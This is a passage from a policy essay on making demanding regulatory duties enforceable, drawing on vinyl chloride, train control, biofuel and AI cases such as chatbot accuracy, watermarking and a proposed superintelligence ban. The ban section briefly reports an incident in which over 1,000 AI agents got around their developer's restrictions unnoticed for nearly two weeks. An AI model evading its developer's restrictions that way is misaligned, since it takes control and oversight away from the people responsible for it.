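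Regulators had less time to act on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from one plant had died of an extremely rare liver cancer. The industry's own exposure limit was 500 parts per million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposed an emergency limit of 50 parts per million in April. In October it set a permanent limit of 1 part per million, averaged over eight hours, to apply from January 1975.

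Companies protested that they could not comply. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* includes a Hooker Chemical representative citing its engineers' "firm opinion" that its plants could not operate while meeting the proposed limit. In a court brief in the ToxicDocs archive, the industry argued that the record held no evidence that the limit was technologically feasible. Independent consultants partly agreed. They told OSHA that engineering could probably reduce average exposure to 2–5 parts per million in vinyl chloride plants and 10–15 in PVC plants. They estimated that reaching 2–5 would raise the price of vinyl chloride by about 4%, and reaching the lowest detectable level by about 72%.

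In *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the limit. The judges noted that companies had made similar predictions about the emergency limit and then made vast improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within months. The court told the companies to have "more faith in their own technological potentialities" and gave them until April 1975.

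But OSHA had conceded that plants would not soon reach 1 part per million for every job. It required engineering controls only as far as feasible, and workers had to wear respirators wherever those controls fell short. Companies could therefore comply from the start, but respirators were expensive and uncomfortable, which gave companies a reason to fix the leaks. Most plants met the limit within about two years, partly by cleaning their reactors with machines instead of sending workers inside to scrape the walls.

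The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* cites a review of several workplace rules by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and reports that nearly all of them cost far less than OSHA had estimated. The project is an advocacy site that collects warnings it considers exaggerated, so it cannot show how often such warnings are right. The review itself, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), concluded that OSHA was weak at judging the potential of leading-edge technology and seldom checked systematically what its rules had achieved.

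Railroads took much longer. Positive train control uses radio and on-board computers to brake a train when its driver makes certain mistakes. Federal accident investigators had raised the idea of automatic control in 1970, but Congress acted only after a 2008 collision in Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. Congress ordered railroads to install the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or highly toxic materials.

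The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 29 railroads as the deadline approached. Its report, *Positive Train Control*, found that 20 expected to be one to five years late. Even those that expected to be on time depended on other companies whose trains shared their tracks. METRO Magazine reported that railroads warned they would probably have to shut down major corridors without an extension. In October 2015 Congress gave them until the end of 2018, and up to two more years if they could show they had met certain criteria.

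Only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018. The others qualified for extensions without penalty as long as they regularly reported progress, according to ENR's *US Railroads Finally Meet Positive Train Control Install Mandate*. The regulator had no power to extend the deadline beyond 2020, and the industry finished two days early.

Railroads showed that they could meet the mandate, but it may still have been poor value. Industry groups expected to spend $10–14 billion, and federal economists put the costs at about 20 times the benefits, according to The Verge Today (2015). The delay also left people at risk. Accident investigators counted more than 150 accidents over 50 years that some form of automatic control could have prevented, including a fatal collision in South Carolina in February 2018, during the first extension of the deadline.

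The biofuel quota failed. In 2007 Congress required American fuel companies to use growing volumes of cellulosic biofuel, made from plant material such as stalks and wood chips. According to Petroleum News, nobody was producing it on a commercial scale at the time. Each year the EPA had to forecast how much producers would make, and the forecast determined how much refiners had to buy. For 2012 it forecast 8.65 million gallons, according to *Court Vacates 2012 Cellulosic Biofuel Requirements* (Bergeson, 2013). Producers made about 22,000 gallons.

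Refiners who could not buy the fuel had to buy credits from the government instead. Open Legal Blog Archive's *DC Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on Biofuels Targets* (2013) recounts that their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, complained of paying for "phantom gallons". The credits cost less than a dollar each, so the 2012 quota would have cost the whole industry less than $10 million, a trivial sum for oil companies. But the payments produced no fuel, and refiners could not avoid them.

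In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit struck down the EPA's biofuel forecast in *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013). The judges accepted most of the EPA's technical method but objected that the agency had deliberately tilted the result upwards to encourage the industry. The EPA had defended this as technology-forcing. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal court vacates key part of EPA’s biofuels requirements* (2013), Judge Williams replied that earlier technology-forcing rules had put pressure on companies with the skill to invent something, whereas this one put pressure on refiners, although the fuel producers had the expertise and stood to profit. Producers faced no financial penalty for missing their own forecasts.

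### Inventing less on purpose

When a company says it cannot meet a rule, that may be true because it has chosen not to look for a solution. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, models this as a game between a regulator and an industry. The regulator cannot see what the industry can do, so it judges by results. If progress leads to strict enforcement and failure leads to postponement, companies gain by investing less in research so that the rule looks infeasible.

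How much they gain depends on whether they believe the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can spend R = €50 million on research. This raises its chance of finding a workable technology from 20% to 80%. Installing the technology would cost c = €200 million, and the fine for missing the deadline is F = €400 million. If x is the chance that the authority really imposes the fine, research pays when

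(0.8 − 0.2) × (xF − c) > R

The left side is the extra chance of success multiplied by the money success saves, which is the expected fine minus the cost of installation. With these figures, x has to exceed about 71%. A company that thinks the authority has a 50% chance of backing down will therefore do no research, and when the deadline comes it will probably be able to say truthfully that it has no solution.

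Suppose the authority promises to excuse any company that did the research and still failed. A company that does the research then expects to spend €210 million, which is the €50 million plus an 80% chance of paying for installation. A company that skips the research expects to lose €40 million + €320 million × x. Research is now the less expensive choice once x exceeds about 53%. Excusing companies that tried therefore strengthens the incentive to try, as long as the authority can distinguish serious research from a show of it.

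A competitor can expose a company that is doing less than it could. In 1972, while American carmakers were asking for more time, Honda showed that a small car with its new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. The American companies could reply that a small Japanese car proved little about large American ones, but it was harder to argue that nobody could meet the limits.

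Holding back works better if the whole industry does it together. The US Justice Department had accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled in 1969 without admitting it and agreed to stop sharing research on emissions. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the settlement also created an "information vacuum", so between 1972 and 1975 the EPA had to assess the technology itself and question the companies at hearings.

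### What separated success from failure

Engineers could already describe a technical way to meet the three rules that worked, but not the biofuel quota. The four rules also differed in how well the regulator could judge excuses, whether companies believed they would be penalized, and whether extra time depended on progress.

| Rule | Known technical path | Could the regulator tell inability from unwillingness? | Credible penalty | Extra time tied to progress |
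|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Partly: catalysts existed but were unproven in mass-produced cars | Largely, through its own assessments and Honda's results | Doubtful against the whole industry, stronger against one laggard | At first, through interim limits |
| Vinyl chloride | Yes, down to a few parts per million | Yes, because exposure fell within months | Moderate: small fines, but costly respirators | In effect, because respirators covered the gap |
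| Train control | Yes, though systems had to work across railroads | Better after 2015, when railroads had to report progress | Weak before 2015, stronger once 2020 was final | Yes, for the years after 2018 |
| Cellulosic biofuel | Not at commercial scale | Refiners plainly could not make the fuel | Certain, but unavoidable | No |

A very large penalty can be less credible than a moderate one. A carmaker faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car it sold in breach, more than most cars cost. The EPA could in effect close the industry, but the court that reviewed its 1972 refusal observed that the agency would surely never do so, because so many American jobs depended on cars. The threat of penalties was more believable under the interim limits because carmakers could meet them. Congress had also written the original limits into the statute as numbers with dates, so the EPA could not avoid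 the subject the way it avoided hazardous air pollutants under the same Act.

The railroads' first deadline had the opposite fault, because Congress set the same date for every company and gave the regulator no way to treat a diligent railroad better than an idle one. GAO (2013) had advised Congress to allow case-by-case extensions where a railroad could show that it needed one and the regulator could verify the need. Congress eventually did something similar, but only after railroads threatened to shut down, which may have taught other industries that such threats work.

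These are four well-known cases from one country, so they cannot prove which condition matters most. But the biofuel case shows that none of the conditions helps if the penalty falls on the wrong company. A larger penalty would not have deterred refiners, only collected more money from them, because a refiner was equally likely to pay whatever it did.

### Keeping unfit products off the market

noyb's argument does not depend on anyone inventing anything. A drug company may not sell a medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective, and nobody calls drug law infeasible because most candidate drugs fail. By the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot cannot give accurate information about people should keep it away from that task until it can.

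Under this argument, large fines also regain the deterrent effect that infeasible duties take away, because a company that cannot make its chatbot accurate can still bring its chance of a fine close to zero by withdrawing it. The burden of waiting for an accurate chatbot then falls on the company that hopes to profit from it, rather than on someone like Holmen, who never chose to have a chatbot describe him.

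The comparison with medicines weakens because a medicine has a few uses and a general-purpose chatbot has thousands, nearly all of them lawful. Withdrawing ChatGPT until its statements about people were all accurate would also take away translation, programming help and much else. An authority could instead ban only the faulty use, as a drug regulator approves a medicine for one illness and not another. That would be fairly easy for a product that landlords or employers buy to check applicants. It would be much harder for a general chatbot, which also makes statements about named people when it summarises a meeting or drafts a reference.

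A narrower rule might forbid chatbots from describing a private individual unless they have found a source. This rule would have covered the false murder story. Developers could comply most of the time but could not guarantee it, so the authority would have to accept some failures or go back to demanding that they withdraw the whole product.

A ban on one company also does little if its rivals have the same fault. Italy's restrictions on ChatGPT and DeepSeek each applied to a single service. If users move to another chatbot that invents facts equally often, people suffer as many false statements as before, and the banned company loses customers to a competitor. If the second chatbot is less accurate, the ban does harm. Starting with one company makes sense if it is clearly worse than the others or if the authority will soon pursue the rest, and noyb could fairly answer that enforcement has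 to begin somewhere. But when every developer has the same fault, neither the public nor the company can easily tell whether the ban is a first step or an arbitrary choice.

### A ban that companies could obey by stopping

A bill in the US Congress would avoid that kind of selectivity, at least among American companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development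 until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The bill is entirely feasible as a ban on future systems, because any company can obey an order not to build a superintelligent system. That order replaces a guarantee that the system would be safe, which nobody knows how to give.

The bill's sponsors argue that the companies have admitted they do not fully understand or control what they are making. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. It also lists earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Casar objects to leaving such decisions to each company's tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this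 works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Critics reply that the ban would cover systems already in use. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy superintelligence or any system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The listed traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. If that description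 is right, the leading developers would be in breach as soon as the ban took effect.

The sponsors may well want that result, since Casar has called for an immediate ban on AI that is "too powerful to control", though he also says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Because the bill forbids possession, a company with an existing model could not comply merely by stopping its research. It would have to delete the model or remove the forbidden traits. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but nobody can yet reliably remove a capability so that an attacker cannot recover it. The ban would still be feasible as a prohibition, because a company could always delete its models, but it would be an infeasible duty for a company that wanted to keep its best ones.

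The uncertainty matters more because the criminal penalties would extend to reckless violations. The definition of superintelligence includes systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human level, and a developer cannot test every possible modification. In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. Developers already use AI in their research, so lawmakers would also have to specify how much of the work a model may do. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

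Some of the bill's critics accept part of its aim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus can see a case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Such a ban has the same selectivity problem among countries as arises among companies, because foreign developers could continue while American ones stopped. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic ban would take effect whether or not it reached any.

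### Watermarking and unlearning

Known methods can watermark long text that is only lightly edited. No penalty will produce a mark that can't be removed, but a strict duty could still push developers towards marks that survive ordinary editing and translation. Regulators can also judge excuses fairly well, because Google has watermarked Gemini's text at scale. A rival that calls this impractical has to explain why, much as Detroit's carmakers had to explain why they couldn't meet emissions standards that Honda had met.

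However, the AI Act's duty is mostly not technology-forcing, because it only follows the state of the art. Much as in Yao's model, a developer that perfects a better watermark may make it the new minimum for everyone, including itself, and so has some reason not to do the research. It has a reason to do the research if it owns the method or can adopt it more cheaply than its rivals. The duty is also only months old, so companies have little basis for guessing how strictly authorities will apply it. And the developer does not control what people do to the text afterwards, although it is in a much better position than a refiner that depends on someone else to produce the fuel.

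The burden of unlearning falls on the right companies, because developers have the expertise, the money and the models. But their technical path is less certain, since none of the affordable methods works well enough yet. Output filters could protect people while engineers work on the source of the problem, as respirators did in the vinyl chloride plants. Whether the law accepts filters even temporarily depends on the unsettled dispute between Hamburg and noyb over whether a model contains personal data.

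The GDPR also gives developers no deadline for making unlearning work and no extension for making progress. The penalty is not very credible either, given how long the complaints against OpenAI have been pending. A data-protection authority would struggle to check a claim of infeasibility, because published tests mostly use small models and a developer can run its own audits on the large ones. The authority could order a developer to try the best published methods on a commercial model and let outside researchers measure the results, which would at least show whether the developer had looked for a solution.

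## How can a demanding duty be written so that it stays enforceable?

Under an absolute duty of accuracy, an authority can prove a breach with one wrong answer from a chatbot. But it can do so against every developer, including one that has halved its errors. Under a less strict duty, that improvement can count in the developer's favor, but the authority then has to show what the developer could have done. Ways of drafting a duty therefore differ in how much they encourage developers to improve and how much the authority has to prove.

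### Feasibility qualifiers

The AI Act's rule on training data began as an infeasible duty. Article 10(3) of the European Commission's 2021 proposal required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". If labellers have a 99.9% chance of getting each medical image right, the chance that a set of 10,000 contains no errors is about 1 in 22,000, and no hospital can collect every rare anatomical variant. A later draft, quoted in Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". The final text, reproduced in EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 10*, requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

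An authority could easily have checked compliance with the vetting duty by asking for the records, but a company could have vetted its data and still left many errors in it. Under the final wording, better data lowers the risk of a penalty. But to prove a breach, an authority must find errors and show that the company could have avoided them.

"Best extent possible" may also be stricter than it looks, because it doesn't mention cost and a company can always pay for another check of each image. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* adds to the confusion by leaving out the qualifier and describing the data as "free of errors".

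The 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes has a more precise qualifier. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that are intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Makers of ordinary image generators could not comply with an absolute ban, because someone will eventually get round any filter. The European Parliament and Council therefore banned general systems only where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can produce them without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

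Under Recital 12 of the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A company that copies its competitors' weak filters meets only the first condition. An authority can enter ordinary prompts, record how often the images appear, and ask the company for evidence that its safeguards work. But the recital is not binding, gives no number for "sufficiently", and does not settle who loses if the evidence is unclear.

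The recital also allows corrective measures to depend on how a developer releases its system, for example as open source. This is realistic, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But it may also reward developers for choosing a release method that leaves them less able to fix problems. One remedy would be to judge what was possible before the release, when the developer could still choose a different method.

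### How courts have read feasibility

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In 1978 OSHA limited exposure to cotton dust, which causes brown lung disease. At least 35,000 current and retired mill workers had the disease's most disabling form. American textile companies asked the courts to read "feasible" as also requiring that the limit's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its cost, which OSHA put at $656.5 million.

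The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). It held that "feasible" meant "capable of being done", and that Congress had already placed workers' health above all other considerations except those that made protecting it unachievable. On that reading, a company can't escape a duty by showing that its costs outweigh its benefits.

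OSHA had applied the qualifier separately to each stage of production. For yarn-making, it set a limit of 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air. Unions wanted 100, which OSHA thought the industry's technology could not achieve, and the companies wanted 500. For weaving, OSHA allowed 750, because dust controls there might not be feasible even with massive spending. Even at 200 micrograms, OSHA expected 13% of yarn workers to develop at least mild disease, compared with 25% at 500.

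But the limits were numbers, so once OSHA had shown that they were feasible for a whole industry, an inspector mainly needed to measure the dust. A feasibility qualifier may work best in the instructions to whoever writes the detailed rule, rather than in the duty that each company has to meet. However, detailed rules take years to write and defend in court, and an AI rule could be out of date by then. A legislature can reduce that problem by fixing the method of measurement in the rule and letting the agency update the number.

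A qualifier such as "feasible" also needs a definition. *Sun Ship Inc* (OSHRC, 1982) shows that the commission that hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations had previously weighed costs against benefits to decide whether a control was economically feasible. It had to revisit this test after the Supreme Court ruled out such weighing when OSHA sets limits for toxic substances. Employers were therefore still learning what "feasible" meant twelve years after Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act.

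British law makes the qualifier stricter by requiring the employer to prove it. Employers must ensure their workers' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". To rely on that defence, an employer must show that the money, time or trouble of a precaution was grossly out of proportion to the risk, and the employer's own finances don't count. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would excuse an employer from fitting a £60,000 machine guard that would prevent £40,000 worth of harm, but the British test probably would not.

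The EU directive on workplace safety has no such qualifier, and the European Commission sued the United Kingdom for adding one. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not proved that the qualifier narrowed the employer's duty. The Commission had conceded that the directive did not require a risk-free workplace. *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a press release from the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, presents the ruling as an endorsement, but the court mainly found that the Commission had not proved its case.

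The British record at least shows that a qualified duty is compatible with good workplace safety. According to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain had 1.1 workplace deaths per 100,000 workers in 2003, compared with an EU average of 2.5. Differences in industry mix and reporting could explain part of that gap, and the regulator advises care with such comparisons. It also notes that some other European countries write absolute duties and let their courts soften them. That can produce similar results, but companies have to wait for a judgment to learn what they must do.

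The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has softened data-protection law in this way. European law bans the processing of sensitive data, such as a person's religion or sex life, with some exceptions, and it restricts the processing of data on criminal convictions. A search engine indexes pages automatically and cannot check them all in advance. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), four people had asked Google to remove links about them. The court held that these rules applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so Google had to check a link when the person concerned asked it to.

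The judgment in *GC and Others v CNIL* turned an impossible duty to screen the whole web into a feasible duty to answer requests to remove links. An authority no longer has to prove what Google could have known in advance, only that Google received a valid request and handled it wrongly. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) objects that nobody has established which exception allows Google to process sensitive data. People also suffer harm from a link until they discover it and complain. But the alternative might have been to declare most web search unlawful.

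A court could read the GDPR's right to rectification in the same way, so that a chatbot developer would have to deal with specific falsehoods after a complaint. This would not excuse OpenAI in the birth-date case, because Schrems did make a request. A court might also expect more of OpenAI than of Google, because ChatGPT generates the false statements itself, while Google was linking to pages that other people had written.

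### Who decides what is possible?

A feasibility qualifier can let the regulated industry set its own standard. AI developers employ many of the leading experts, keep their best methods secret and send staff to the committees that write technical standards. If common practice defines the state of the art, the industry can keep its duties light by adopting better methods slowly. At worst, developers who all breached the unqualified duty would all meet the qualified one without changing anything. An authority that suspects developers of delaying has to prove that a better method would have worked on a model it may not be able to examine.

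Something similar happened in American schools under the 2002 No Child Left Behind Act, which required every pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014 but let each state define proficiency. Some states lowered their standards, which brought them closer to the target without improving what pupils learned.

Courts have sometimes refused to accept common practice as the limit of a duty. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, since a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Radios were already on sale, however, so the same reasoning would help an authority mainly where its experts can point to a published unlearning method that works.

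Legislators can also choose a stricter phrase. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court compared three in its *Kalkar* decision of 1978, about a nuclear reactor:

| Legal phrase | What it demands | What the authority has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | The prevailing view in the field |
| State of the art | The most advanced workable methods, even if most companies don't use them | Which side is right when engineers disagree |
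| State of science and technology | Whatever the latest research shows to be necessary | What the research shows, even if nobody can yet build it |

German law applied the strictest phrase to nuclear plants, so a plant that could not meet it got no licence. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which seems closer to the lenient end of the range. A stricter phrase gives companies more reason to look for better methods, but it also leaves the authority with more technical disputes to settle.

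A legislature can make a demanding duty easier to enforce by giving the company the burden of proof, as British safety law does, because the company knows which methods it tested and what they cost. The GDPR already requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles, including accuracy. People accused of a crime are normally presumed innocent, so reversing the burden needs a good reason, but the English Court of Appeal accepted it for workplace safety in 2002. The more practical danger is that companies will meet the burden with impressive paperwork. An authority can guard against this by asking for test results that outsiders can reproduce.

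Public benchmarks would help keep a demanding duty enforceable. Under Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, the government sets energy-efficiency targets for appliances based on the most efficient models on the market, so manufacturers that lag behind can't keep the target low. A similar rule for chatbots could start from the lowest error rate that any comparable product achieves in an independent test. Developers might train their models to pass the test, so the testers would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. The leading developer might also hold back an improvement to avoid a stricter target, although it would lose a selling point.

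Scheduled tightening deals with that problem more directly. If the permitted error rate falls every year regardless of what companies achieve, none of them can keep it high by doing less research. But the limit may tighten faster than the technology improves, which would make the duty infeasible again. The EU tightens its carbon dioxide limits for new cars in steps announced years ahead. In 2025, when several carmakers were likely to miss that year's target, the EU let them average their emissions over three years. A law could limit such relief to companies that prove they did serious research and that no competitor has met the target.

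### Requiring companies to state their error rates

A duty can also require a company to measure how well its system works and publish the result honestly. Any company can do this, even if its system works poorly. Buyers can then compare products, and an authority only has to prove that the published figure is wrong.

Delbianco and colleagues designed a certificate of this kind for text watermarks. The provider sets two maximum error rates, one for finding its watermark in text that lacks it and one for ruling it out in text that has it. The detector has three possible results: the evidence supports the watermark, the evidence does not support it, or the test is inconclusive.

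The detector gives each text a score, which is higher when the watermark seems stronger, and compares a disputed text's score with those of two sets of texts, one known to be marked and the other known to be unmarked. Suppose 4 of 999 unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed one. The detector adds one to both numbers, giving 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. This is below the chosen limit of 1%, so the detector rules out "unmarked". Suppose also that 300 of 999 marked texts score at least as low as the disputed one. The same calculation gives 301 in 1,000, or about 30%. This is above the limit of 10%, so "marked" remains possible and the detector reports that the evidence supports the watermark. If it ruled out both explanations or neither, the result would be inconclusive.

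In the researchers' simulations, the detector falsely found a watermark in 0.86% to 1.05% of cases, against a promised limit of 1%, and falsely ruled one out in 9.4% to 10%, against a limit of 10%. When simulated editing increased from none to 40% of tokens, the share of marked texts that the detector confirmed fell from 88% to 3%, but nearly all the other results were inconclusive rather than wrong. The error limits hold only if the known texts resemble the disputed one in length, editing and predictability.

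A regulator could catch some false claims with a simple test. Delbianco and colleagues found that a common mathematical shortcut would lead a provider to claim that its detector still worked after someone replaced 36% of the tokens in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The true limit in the simulation was 20%. To check such a claim, a regulator could replace 30% of the tokens in a few hundred marked texts, run the detector and count the failures.

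The main weakness of limiting only errors is that a company could comply with a useless detector that always answers "inconclusive". Delbianco and colleagues also warn that a poor detector may give its provider more freedom, because low reliability can justify restricting who may use it. The law could require providers to publish the share of inconclusive results for each length of text and cap that share for long, lightly edited text, where detectors are known to work.

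### Fixed and conditional start dates

When a duty depends on unfinished technical standards, legislators can set a fixed date for enforcement or wait until the standards are ready. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads an association of small technology companies, argued for waiting in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (2025). He wrote that, as of October 2025, European standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 standards needed for the AI Act. He proposed that enforcement against small and medium-sized companies begin no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, guidance and official testing schemes were ready.

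If the duty applied only once all the standards were ready, small companies would never have to guess what the law required. But that condition would be hard to meet. If each of 45 standards independently had a 98% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all of them were would be only 40%. A conditional date also gives companies a reason to delay the standards, which some of them help write.

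The European Commission proposed a compromise in November 2025. The duties would start when the standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products. Parliament and the member states made those two deadlines the fixed start dates, hoping for greater clarity and predictability, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026).

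How much a company gains by delaying the standards depends on the rule. Assume that each month without the duties saves it €1 million, and that the standards would otherwise allow a start in July 2027:

| Start date | What the company gains by delaying the standards |
|---|---|
| Conditional, with no deadline | €1 million for every month of delay, without limit |
| Conditional, but December 2027 at the latest | Up to €5 million |
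| Fixed at December 2027 | Nothing, unless legislators postpone the date again |

Because of the exception in the last row, a fixed date removes the incentive to delay only if companies believe that legislators will keep to it. If missing standards raised the chance of another 16-month postponement by ten percentage points, delay would be worth €1.6 million to the company even under a fixed date.

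The deadline would be more believable with a fallback. The AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical specifications when standards are missing or inadequate. Legislators could have required the Commission to publish these specifications six months before the deadline if the standards were late. Companies that delayed the standards would then lose influence over the rules, because the Commission would write them instead. Toffaletti's proposal is easier to defend for the small companies it was meant for, because they have little power to delay a standard.

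Conditional dates also give an authority more to prove. Before it can act, it may have to show that every relevant standard and testing scheme was ready. With a fixed date, it only has to show that the date has passed, though a company could still argue that it had no reasonable way to know what an open-ended duty required.

### Priorities, waivers and escalating sanctions

Authorities can also make a badly drafted duty more workable through their enforcement policy. France's CNIL, for example, announces its inspection priorities each year. This makes a penalty more likely for the chosen breaches without changing what the authority has to prove. Companies may conclude that they can ignore their other duties, but an authority can discourage this by reserving a few cases for random checks. If it picks one of 100 violators at random each year and fines it €20 million, each violator's expected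 loss is €200,000 a year, which is enough to justify complying with duties that cost less than that.

A waiver excuses a breach if the violator does something else. By 2011, nearly half of American public schools were missing their annual targets under No Child Left Behind, and Congress could not agree on a new law. The Obama administration offered to waive the 2014 deadline for states that adopted its preferred policies on academic standards, failing schools and teacher evaluation. More than 40 states accepted. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because it had not made state test results part of teachers' evaluations.

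The waivers replaced a target that no state could reach with conditions that states could meet. To enforce them, officials only had to prove that a state had broken one. Critics objected that the administration was using an impossible law to impose policies Congress had never approved. In 2015 Congress replaced the Act and limited the conditions officials could attach to waivers. A legislature can avoid this dispute by writing the conditions into the law itself, as Congress eventually did for railroads that were late with train control.

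Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more general approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator starts with persuasion. If the company resists, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It eases off when the company starts to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite pictured this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, because most cases should end there if companies believe the regulator is willing to use the penalties at the top.

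Escalation suits a duty that companies can meet only in part, because the authority can base the sanction on how a company responds to a specific instruction. For example, an authority might tell a developer to test three published unlearning methods within six months. To impose a sanction, it would then have to prove only that the developer had not done so. The British cookie campaign worked much like this.

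However, American paper mills did not respond to warnings that carried no penalty, and an authority that takes more than two years over a complaint can hardly escalate. Companies may also doubt that an authority would use the harshest sanction in the enforcement pyramid, because suspending a popular chatbot would harm millions of users. An authority therefore needs intermediate sanctions, such as daily penalties or an order to switch off one function. Regular friendly contact can also make officials too sympathetic to the companies they supervise. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite suggested giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and the power to take companies to court. At present a group like noyb can't examine OpenAI's test results.

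### Rewriting the duty to correct false statements

Read literally and applied to every answer, the GDPR's right to rectification requires a chatbot developer to ensure that its product never repeats a falsehood about a person who has complained. A more enforceable version might read:

1. When a person shows that a chatbot has made a false statement about them, the provider must ensure within 30 days that no more than 1% of answers to relevant questions repeat it.
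2. If the provider cannot correct the statement, it must block answers on that point. If this is not enough, it must offer to block all answers about the person.
3. An independent body must test each major chatbot twice a year with secret questions about private individuals who have agreed to take part. It must publish the shares of false answers and of refusals.
4. The authority must set a maximum for each share, based on the best comparable chatbot, and lower the maximum for false answers every year. A provider that seeks more time must prove that it needs it.

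The blocking rule makes the duty to respond to complaints feasible, since OpenAI told Schrems that it could filter answers about him. The 1% allowance is for questions that get past a filter, such as those that describe him without using his name. A developer that does the required work can now expect to avoid a penalty, so raising the fine once again gives it more reason to comply.

To check the birth date, the authority could ask the chatbot 1,000 differently worded questions and count how many answers repeat the wrong date. It should allow for bad luck, because a chatbot with a true rate of exactly 1% will sometimes do worse in a test. The following thresholds keep the chance of wrongly accusing such a company below 1%, assuming that the questions are varied enough for the errors to be independent:

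| Questions asked | Wrong answers needed to prove a breach | Chance of catching a true rate of 3% | Chance of catching a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9 | 55% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 19 | 99% | Almost 100% |

If 19 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the authority could show that the company had exceeded a known limit even after a complaint and 30 days to act. It would not need to examine the model or prove that a better unlearning method existed. It could also argue negligence more easily, because the company could have blocked the answers but did not. Under the literal duty, the company could reply that nobody knows how to prevent such errors.

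Companies might prefer blocking to correction because it is cheaper. The cap on refusals limits this, though it would have to allow for people who want to be left out. A politician might also try to use the rule to suppress an embarrassing truth. For that reason, anyone who invokes the rule has to show that the statement is false, and the provider must first try to block only the disputed point.

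noyb could object that the new version weakens a fundamental right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees everyone the right to have data about them rectified, and it has no 1% allowance. The Court of Justice might reject the allowance for that reason, although in *GC and Others* it was willing to fit a strict duty to what a company could do. Schrems would still have gained something from the redraft, since an authority could have tested ChatGPT a month after his complaint.
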